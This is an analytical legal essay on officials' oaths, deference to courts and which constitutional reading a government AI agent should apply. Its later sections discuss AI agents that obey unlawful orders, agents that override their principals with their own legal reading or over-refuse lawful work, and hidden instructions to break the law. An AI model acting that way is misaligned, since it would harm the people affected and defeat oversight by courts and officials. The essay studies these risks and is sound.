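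Gibson also denied that a judge breaks his oath by applying an unconstitutional law, because the fault belongs to the legislature that made it. He warned that if judges could refuse to apply laws they thought invalid, the same right would belong to "every officer whose agency might be necessary" to carry them out. Jefferson would have accepted at least part of that conclusion, but Gibson thought it would constantly risk bringing the government to a halt. His dissent concerned state laws that conflicted with the state constitution. He accepted that state judges must set aside laws that violate the federal Constitution, because the Supremacy Clause expressly requires it.

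In 1845 Gibson gave up his opposition to judicial review. He explained that a convention had rewritten Pennsylvania's constitution without objecting to the courts' practice, and that experience had shown the need for it. Neither reason concerns the oath, and his point that the oath covers only an officer's duties is still the best answer to the argument that it justifies judicial review. The same point works equally well against *Cooper v. Aaron*, which used the oath to demand obedience from state officials. Anyone who accuses a governor of breaking his oath by disagreeing with the Court must first show that his office requires him to follow the Court.

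### Keeping the oath while following someone else

Lower-court judges swear to support the Constitution and routinely apply Supreme Court decisions they think are wrong. Marshall accepted this duty himself. In 1807, four years after *Marbury*, he presided over Aaron Burr's treason trial in Virginia. Prosecutors relied on a passage in one of Marshall's Supreme Court opinions that seemed to widen the Constitution's definition of treason. Marshall argued at length that they had misread it. But he conceded that if the Court had widened the definition, its decision "would be submitted to", and the trial court could only try to bring the question before the Supreme Court again.

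James Madison thought legislators could defer in a similar way. In an 1831 letter that the Heritage Foundation quotes, he wrote that a legislator should take "the same view of the official oath" as a judge does. He was explaining why he had signed the bill for the Bank of the United States in 1816 after arguing in 1791 that Congress had no power to create such a bank. He believed years of practice had settled the question, and that he could accept that without breaking his oath. In 1832, Jackson took the opposite view of the same bank.

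In a passage Walsh quotes, Alexander and Schauer argue that expecting other officials to defer to the Supreme Court is no more contrary to the Constitution's text than expecting lower-court judges to do so. Departmentalists have a good reply, though it depends on Article III rather than the oath. They can say that Article III places lower courts beneath one Supreme Court, while nothing places the president beneath it.

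Departmentalists face the same difficulty inside the executive branch. A clerk in the Park Service swears the same oath as its director. If the oath required each of them to act on their own reading of the Constitution, the clerk could reject the president's interpretation as freely as the president rejects the Court's. Defenders of presidential independence rarely want that. They have to base the clerk's duty to obey on the president's control of the executive branch, so the president's final authority there cannot come from the oath.

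### What the oath adds

Even when other law defines an officer's job, the oath requires him to do it honestly. In a 1972 case reproduced by FindLaw, the Supreme Court upheld an oath that Massachusetts required of public employees. The Court treated promises to support the Constitution as a general commitment to live by constitutional processes, not as a source of specific duties.

That commitment can restrain people when their own preferences conflict with it. After the *Prigg* decision, which helped slaveholders recapture people who had escaped, Justice Story wrote that he opposed slavery but could not "repudiate my solemn obligations at pleasure". After the 2020 election, Rusty Bowers, the Republican speaker of Arizona's House, cited his oath when he refused to help submit a false slate of presidential electors. The Christian Post takes his refusal as evidence against Gibson and against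 James Wilson, who had told the Convention that oaths were only a "left-handed security". An oath gives an official a public reason to resist his own party, though Bowers might have refused without one.

Re explains this force by treating the oath as a promise to the public. An official's duty depends on what people understood by "the Constitution" when he took the oath, including the accepted rules for changing it. An official who takes office today has therefore promised to respect the ban on racial segregation, whatever he thinks of the reasoning in *Brown*. A supremacist could argue that anyone sworn in today also promises to follow the Court, because the public expects it. But the public seems to accept a weaker rule than the one in *Cooper*, so the promise would probably cover less.

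The law professors Bernick and Green put more weight on what all the oaths have in common. The current justices took their oaths between 1991 and 2022, yet they claim to fulfil them by speaking about the same Constitution. If everyone swears to the same thing, an officer's sincere belief about it does not change what he promised. His sincerity can excuse an honest mistake, but it doesn't authorize him to impose that mistake on others.

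### When a superior reads the Constitution differently

Suppose the Supreme Court has ruled for Ruiz, and the president orders the director to keep fining Cole. The director thinks the fines would violate the First Amendment. He can object and ask the Office of Legal Counsel for its opinion. If the question is debatable, he can probably follow that opinion and still keep his oath, just as a trial judge can follow a precedent she dislikes.

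If an officer is certain that an order is unconstitutional, obeying it would make him what Marshall described as a knowing instrument for violating the Constitution. Military law offers a workable model. It presumes that orders are lawful and requires soldiers to obey them, but the presumption does not protect someone who follows a patently illegal order, such as one to commit a crime. By the same reasoning, a civilian officer should refuse an order that clearly violates the Constitution, but not every order that decides a close question differently than he would have.

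The director could also resign, which would let him avoid fining Cole without claiming power to overrule the president. Senator James Bayard of Delaware similarly resigned during the Civil War. He had argued that Congress could not make senators swear an oath of past loyalty in addition to the one Article VI requires, but the Senate disagreed.

Resignation may not prevent the act, however. In October 1973 Attorney General Elliot Richardson resigned rather than obey Richard Nixon's order to dismiss the Watergate prosecutor. His deputy also refused, but the next official in line carried out the order. Richardson's resignation mattered because he gave up his office and the public understood why.

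### Whether the argument reaches an AI agent

Suppose the Park Service assigns an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision, to issue fines. The agent has sworn no oath. It could print the words of one, but if the duty comes from a promise, as Re argues, printing them would create a duty only if the system can make promises. The agent also faces none of the usual consequences for breaking an oath. Congress cannot impeach it, and a judge cannot jail it for contempt. It might refuse a task, but it has no office to resign and no career to lose, and the agency could replace it the same day. The oath argument therefore does not seem to apply to the agent itself, though this is an inference from what oaths do for people, not a settled legal rule.

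An agency would probably also run many copies of the same system. If 1,000 rangers each have an independent 5 per cent chance of misreading an order, about 50 will get it wrong, and their colleagues may notice. If 1,000 copies of one system share a single reading with the same chance of error, all of them will get it wrong one time in twenty, and otherwise none will. The expected number of mistakes is 50 in both cases. The copies would treat Ruiz and Cole alike, and the agency could correct them all at once, but no copy would be likely to object when the shared reading was mistaken. Letting each copy act on its own interpretation would therefore not provide the independent judgment that departmentalists value in separate officers.

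The duty could instead rest on the director who deploys the system. He has sworn to discharge his office faithfully and without any purpose of evasion, so he should not use software to do what he may not do himself. He therefore seems obliged to find out how the agent reads the law before he uses it, check its decisions and stop it when it goes wrong. But he can't review thousands of fines individually, and he may honestly not know about a particular mistake. Suing him may not help much either. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues point out in *Law-Following AI* that immunity rules often protect the government and its agents from liability for unlawful acts.

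O'Keefe and colleagues propose to place legal duties directly on AI agents and to require designs that make the agents obey. Such a requirement would serve part of the purpose of an oath. Randolph wanted state officers to swear because they would carry out federal law while owing loyalty to someone else, and an AI agent that is loyal only to its user presents a similar danger. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that a government staffed by agents willing to follow unlawful orders would be more prone to tyranny than one staffed by people. Bowers could refuse because he had a conscience and a public promise to cite, whereas an agent would refuse only if someone had built or trained it to.

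Wilson's doubt about oaths also applies to design requirements. He told the Convention that a good government did not need oaths and a bad one did not deserve support. A government that wants obedient software has an incentive to weaken or ignore the requirement, so someone outside the agency would have to test the systems. The designers would also need more than an instruction to support the Constitution, because that instruction does not settle whether an agent should fine Cole after the Court has ruled for Ruiz.

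## Deciding which reading a government AI system treats as final

Before the Park Service lets an AI agent issue fines, it has to decide whose interpretation of the Constitution the agent will apply. Section 7 of Executive Order 14215, which Donald Trump signed on 18 February 2025, already sets a rule for human employees by making the legal opinions of the president and the attorney general "controlling on all employees in the conduct of their official duties". *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (2025), the order's text in the Federal Register, lets an employee present a contrary reading as the position of the United States only with permission from the president or written permission from the attorney general.

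The order covers agencies that earlier presidents had treated as independent, but not the Federal Reserve's decisions on monetary policy. It contains no instructions for employees if the attorney general's opinion conflicts with a court order. Officials must carry it out "consistent with applicable law", which leaves room for the duty to obey judgments. However, the order gives Ben Cole no right he could enforce in court. It also uses a statutory definition of "employee" that covers officers and people appointed to the civil service, not software, so it applies to an AI agent only through the people who set it up.

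### How legal opinions came to bind the executive

Since 1969, a regulation has made the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) responsible for writing the attorney general's opinions. Almost everyone in government treats those opinions as binding on all of the executive branch except the president. In a case reproduced by FindLaw, a federal court noted that OLC appears to concede that its formal opinions are legally binding.

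Clarke and Epps argue that the legal basis for this practice is weak. The Judiciary Act of 1789 told the attorney general to give "advice and opinion", and the earliest opinions were letters that recommended a course of action. In 1882, when some Interior Department officials were reluctant to follow an opinion, Attorney General Benjamin Brewster told the president that such opinions were "advisory only". In 1918, during the First World War, Woodrow Wilson ordered departments to treat them as binding. In 1979, Jimmy Carter required agencies whose heads he could dismiss to take their legal disputes with each other to the attorney general before going to court. Neither order went as far as OLC's modern claim to give controlling advice on any important legal question. Clarke and Epps suggest that the practice may have grown because the government needs one legal position, or because the Justice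 Department wanted more power.

Order 14215 gives the practice firmer support, but it does not ensure that the advice is good. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Best Practices for OLC Legal Advice and Written Opinions* (2010) commits the office to its best understanding of the law, not "an advocate's defense" of what the administration wants to do. The office also acknowledges there that courts will probably never rule on many of the questions it answers, so its advice may be final. OLC often gives advice orally or by email, and by one estimate that Clarke and Epps cite, it has published only about 60 per cent of its opinions. An AI agent can apply this advice only if someone gives it to the agent, and when the advice is secret, outsiders cannot check whether the agent has applied it correctly.

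Jack Goldsmith accepts that the president has the final say on legal questions within the executive branch. In *Trump Is the Law for the Executive Branch*, published in Executive Functions, he objects that the second Trump administration removed the detached lawyers who used to tell presidents no. In February 2025, he reported hearing that the White House had sidelined the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), and noted that Trump's first citizenship order contradicted an OLC opinion. He compares a president who declares his own wishes lawful without consulting the law to a court that decides cases without regard to the law.

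### Agents that refuse unlawful orders

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe and colleagues propose that an AI agent in a high-stakes government job should serve its user but refuse to break a specified set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. They call an agent without this limit an "AI henchman", which would obey the law only when breaking it seemed likely to do its user more harm than good.

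O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate the danger with a prison. A prisoner needs daily medicine for a month to save his eyesight. The warden, angry at a disrespectful remark, forges a doctor's note to stop the medicine, and the prisoner's sight is permanently damaged. The prisoner can sue a human warden for violating his constitutional rights, and the state will probably pay the damages. But if an AI agent runs the prison and sends the false note, the prisoner may have nobody to sue. The statute he would rely on covers only a "person", the staff who withheld the medicine did not know the note was false, and in some states the government is immune. They conclude that the law should keep AI agents out of such jobs unless the agents demonstrably follow the law. Courts could also set aside official directives issued by an AI henchman.

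The forged note is an easy case, because the Supreme Court held in 1976 that prison officials may not intentionally interfere with prescribed treatment. The leaflet law is harder, because the branches disagree about what the Constitution requires. O'Keefe and colleagues leave contested law to further research, but they discuss two approaches. An agent could rely on its own legal reasoning, but it might reach radically unorthodox conclusions and destabilise the legal order by acting on them. It could instead predict how a court would rule, which they find more appealing because courts already have authority to resolve legal disputes.

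In his 1994 advice, Walter Dellinger also asked presidents to predict the Supreme Court's rulings. An AI agent making such predictions would need limits on what it could consider. Otherwise, it might forecast a government victory because a judge takes bribes, officials can hide the evidence, or the president will pardon everyone involved, none of which would make the act legal. Federal judges face a milder version of this problem when they must predict how a state's highest court would decide a question of state law. They may consider that court's past decisions, but not the chance that the justice with the deciding vote could be corrupted. Prediction is also of little use for questions that courts are unlikely to hear, where OLC's advice matters most.

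O'Keefe and colleagues do not want perfect obedience to every law, since some disobedience is probably necessary for the law to develop. They also ask whether Congress would intrude on the president's authority by requiring executive agents to reject his interpretation. A requirement to obey court judgments would be the easiest to defend, because most departmentalists agree that the president has no power to override them.

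### Four rules applied to Ruiz and Cole

Suppose the attorney general has advised that the leaflet law is valid, that any contrary court decision is wrong, and that the Park Service should fine everyone whom no injunction protects. The agent's own analysis finds that the law violates the First Amendment. The agency could make the agent follow one of these rules:

- **The executive's reading.** Apply the opinions of the president, the attorney general and OLC.
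- **Judgments in force.** Obey any court order that covers the person, unless a court has stayed or reversed it. Otherwise apply the executive's reading.
- **Judgments and Supreme Court precedent.** Obey court orders, and apply the Supreme Court's constitutional decisions to everyone. Otherwise apply the executive's reading.
- **The system's own reading.** Apply whatever interpretation the agent's analysis supports.

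| Rule | Ruiz, whom an injunction protects | Cole, after the Supreme Court rules for Ruiz | Cole in Oregon, after a Virginia district court rules for Ruiz | Cole, before any ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The executive's reading | No fine, unless the attorney general changes the advice | Fine | Fine | Fine |
| Judgments in force | No fine | Fine | Fine | Fine |
| Judgments and Supreme Court precedent | No fine | No fine | Fine | Fine |
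| The system's own reading | No fine | No fine | No fine | No fine |

The bottom row looks best for Cole only because the agent concluded that this law is invalid. If it had found the law valid, it would fine him in every case, and Ana Ruiz too, despite her injunction. The second column also depends on the attorney general's advice. If the government kept the promise it made in *CASA* to respect the Supreme Court's opinions, the first three rules would all protect Cole in that column.

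The first three rules give the same answer in the last two columns. Goldsmith points out that courts never review most of what the executive does, so a large share of an agent's work would fall in those columns. Even an agency that deferred to the courts would therefore need honest lawyers of its own.

The agency could protect Cole in Oregon by having the agent treat every court's opinion as law everywhere. But one district judge could then stop the fines nationwide, which would recreate the universal injunction in software. O'Keefe and colleagues worry about giving a single judge that much power over every agent. They suggest sending disputes about the law that governs such agents to a panel of district judges drawn at random from around the country. If one judge in five held an eccentric view, a plaintiff who could choose the judge could always get that view. One judge drawn at random would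 produce it 20 per cent of the time, and a majority of three such judges about half as often:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

### When the executive's reading is final

Treating the executive's reading as final has the advantage of holding software and staff to the same rule. The president is elected, can correct a mistake for every agency at once, and already has the final say over the clerks whom the AI agent would replace. It would be strange if an agency could avoid following the attorney general's opinion by giving a clerk's work to a machine.

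The best objection is that this rule lets the president decide the limits of his own power, and that human employees now limit that power in ways an AI agent would not. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) lists some of these checks. Employees have legal protection if they refuse an illegal order, and they may face prosecution under a later president if they obey it. They also leak information. Reporters and Congress learned of many past abuses from people inside the government, whereas an agency would design its software to keep secrets.

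Legal advice might also disappear from the process. Alan Rozenshtein, in a conversation with Goldsmith in *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, imagined an "oracle" that officials must consult before they carry out a policy. Engineers would train it on the president's speeches and posts, then adjust it as he reviewed samples of its decisions. Goldsmith doubted that anyone could build a reliable one within five years, partly because a president's wishes change. He also asked what would happen to the facts and arguments that officials now bring to a decision. Rozenshtein answered that the system would only have to reflect what the president wants better than the existing chain of command does.

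An oracle of this kind predicts what the president would want, not what the law requires. But if the president's interpretation is final and nobody has to write it down, an agency could easily treat the two as the same. The agent would fine Cole because the president would probably want him fined, and no lawyer would have to explain why the First Amendment allows it.

### Whether software can obey a court automatically

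O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter ask whether engineers could design executive AI to comply with court orders automatically. This would suit some orders well, such as Ruiz's injunction, which forbids one act against one named person. The agent could check her name before issuing a fine. A system that tracked deadlines could also have prepared a detained man's release papers before Judge Schiltz's deadline, which officials in Minnesota missed. Automation would help most where officials disobey through neglect or overwork.

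Other orders require judgment. An agent told to "facilitate" Kilmar Abrego Garcia's release from a foreign prison would have to decide how much effort that requires. Class definitions can also be unclear, as Judge Boardman's was about ambassadors' children. The agency's lawyers would have to tell the agent what such orders mean, and they could narrow them as they have narrowed orders to human officials. Someone would also have to enter each order into the system. If only the agency could do so, it might withhold orders it disliked, but if anyone could, the agent might follow a forged one.

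Baude's exception for judgments issued without jurisdiction would be hard to build into an AI system. If the attorney general could make the system disregard an order by invoking the exception, the system would again be treating the executive's reading as final. A reliable version would have to require the government to ask a higher court for a stay.

The most serious objection is that the rule doesn't protect Cole until he sues, and software makes it easy to keep fining people like him. Suppose rangers can issue 200 leaflet fines a day and an agent using park cameras can issue 5,000. The families in the original citizenship class waited 27 days for an injunction against Order 14418. In that time, the rangers would issue 5,400 fines and the agent 135,000. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that agents may act too quickly for a court to intervene, leaving people to seek compensation afterwards, which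 is hard to get from the federal government.

### Building *Dred Scott* into software

Adding Supreme Court precedent would stop those fines as soon as the Court ruled for Ruiz, but the system would also carry out the Court's worst decisions just as thoroughly.

If the Treasury had used an AI agent in 1862 to decide who could command a ship in the coastal trade, a rule of fixed deference to the Court would have required the agent to apply *Dred Scott* and turn away every free Black sailor. Under either of the first two rules, the agent could have followed Attorney General Bates's advice that they were citizens. An agent that deferred to the Court would also have refused to enforce that year's ban on slavery in the territories, so slaveholders would have had nothing to challenge. When people have to apply a bad precedent, a few may refuse and create a test case, but identical copies of one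 program would all apply it.

This is the best objection to the rule, but the alternatives also have a poor record. Following the executive's reading would have helped Black sailors under Abraham Lincoln and hurt them under his predecessor, James Buchanan, who supported *Dred Scott*. A rule of obeying only judgments would have let school boards' software in the South keep assigning pupils by race after *Brown* in any district that nobody had sued. Software that applied Supreme Court precedent would have ended those assignments throughout the South.

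The settlement argument supports deference to the Court here, because an agency that uses the same AI agent everywhere needs a single answer. The agency could keep that answer and still let the Court reconsider a precedent if a named official openly authorised one test case and accepted responsibility for it. O'Keefe and colleagues' point about useful disobedience would then apply to that official, whom the public can hold to account, rather than to the agent.

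### When the system follows its own reading

The case for letting an agent follow its own reading rests on the last column of the table. Suppose no court has ruled and the executive's lawyers approve something monstrous, such as jailing the opposition party without trial. An agent that follows its own reading could refuse, while under the other three rules it would comply.

But this rule also gives the agent the final word in ordinary disputes, although it was neither elected nor confirmed by the Senate. Its interpretation would depend partly on how a company trained it. An update could change how the First Amendment was applied in every national park overnight, without a public vote or a written opinion that Cole could read. Elections and impeachment can check a president's reading, but they affect an AI agent only through the officials who bought it, and under this rule the agent would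 not defer to them.

A narrower version, like the military rule on patently illegal orders, would let the agent refuse clearly illegal acts but not decide close questions for itself. It would stop the forged medical note and probably the mass arrests, but not the fine against Cole as long as lawyers reasonably disagree about leaflets. Someone would still have to decide how clear the illegality must be, and an agent that refuses too readily could halt lawful work.

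### Who decides what "lawful use" means

AI developers already tell their agents to follow the law, according to O'Keefe and colleagues. That instruction alone does not determine which of the four rules applies, because the attorney general and the Supreme Court may both claim to be describing the law. Government contracts have raised the same problem.

In early 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, proposed a standard clause for AI contracts. According to Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause*, the draft gave the government an irrevocable licence to use a contractor's system "for any lawful Government purpose" and overrode conflicting commercial terms. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* reports that the Defense Department had similarly insisted on using Anthropic's Claude model for "all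 lawful purposes", and that after the dispute the government ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.

The courts have divided over how far the government could go in response. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that on 27 August Judge Rita Lin struck down the wider measures against Anthropic, holding that the Pentagon may reject a vendor's terms and buy elsewhere but may not punish the vendor for refusing its demands. But the federal appeals court in Washington backed the Pentagon's removal of Anthropic from its supply chain under a procurement statute, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*. These disputes concern how the government may treat a supplier and do not settle who decides whether a particular use of AI is lawful.

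A licence for "any lawful purpose" does little to limit a user who decides what is lawful. An agency would normally ask its own lawyers, who must follow the attorney general. The executive's reading would then determine what the licence allows, at least until someone with standing went to court. But if the contractor reserved that decision for itself, a private company could veto policies that Congress and the courts had approved.

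GSA pulled back from the broad licence in its June draft, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), and a final version took effect on 19 October. The law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that the final clause prevails over conflicting contractor policies and terms of service. The clause therefore overrides a particular restriction on use only if it gives the government a right that the restriction would take away.

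Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, describes several terms that affect an agent's behaviour:

- The contractor must make reasonable efforts to have the model answer factual questions accurately and admit uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- It must tell the government within seven days about changes that materially weaken the model's guardrails.
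- The government may test the model for bias, truthfulness, safety and any other factor it chooses.
- The government may suspend use of the model at any time.

None of these terms specifies whose interpretation an agent should follow. Because of the duty to admit uncertainty, an agent might warn a ranger that courts disagree about the leaflet law, but the warning would not settle whether to fine Cole. The power to suspend matters more in practice, because if an agent refused to issue fines, the agency could replace it with one that complied.

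Testing could help reveal which rule an agent actually follows. A tester could give it Cole's file several times, changing only the legal authority: an injunction that covers him, a Supreme Court precedent, a ruling from another state, or nothing. The tester would then repeat the test with a law that the agent's own analysis supports. If the agent's answers changed with the merits of the law but not with the authority, it would be following its own reading, whatever its instructions were.

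But the clause lets the government choose the tests, so an agency that wants to fine Cole could test only for obedience. O'Keefe and colleagues would require developers to disclose which laws they tell their agents to follow and how reliably the agents do so. The 2026 research agenda also includes the question of how Congress and the public could be confident that a system has no hidden instructions to break the law under certain conditions. An agency's own tests cannot give them that confidence if the agency has a reason to hide such instructions.
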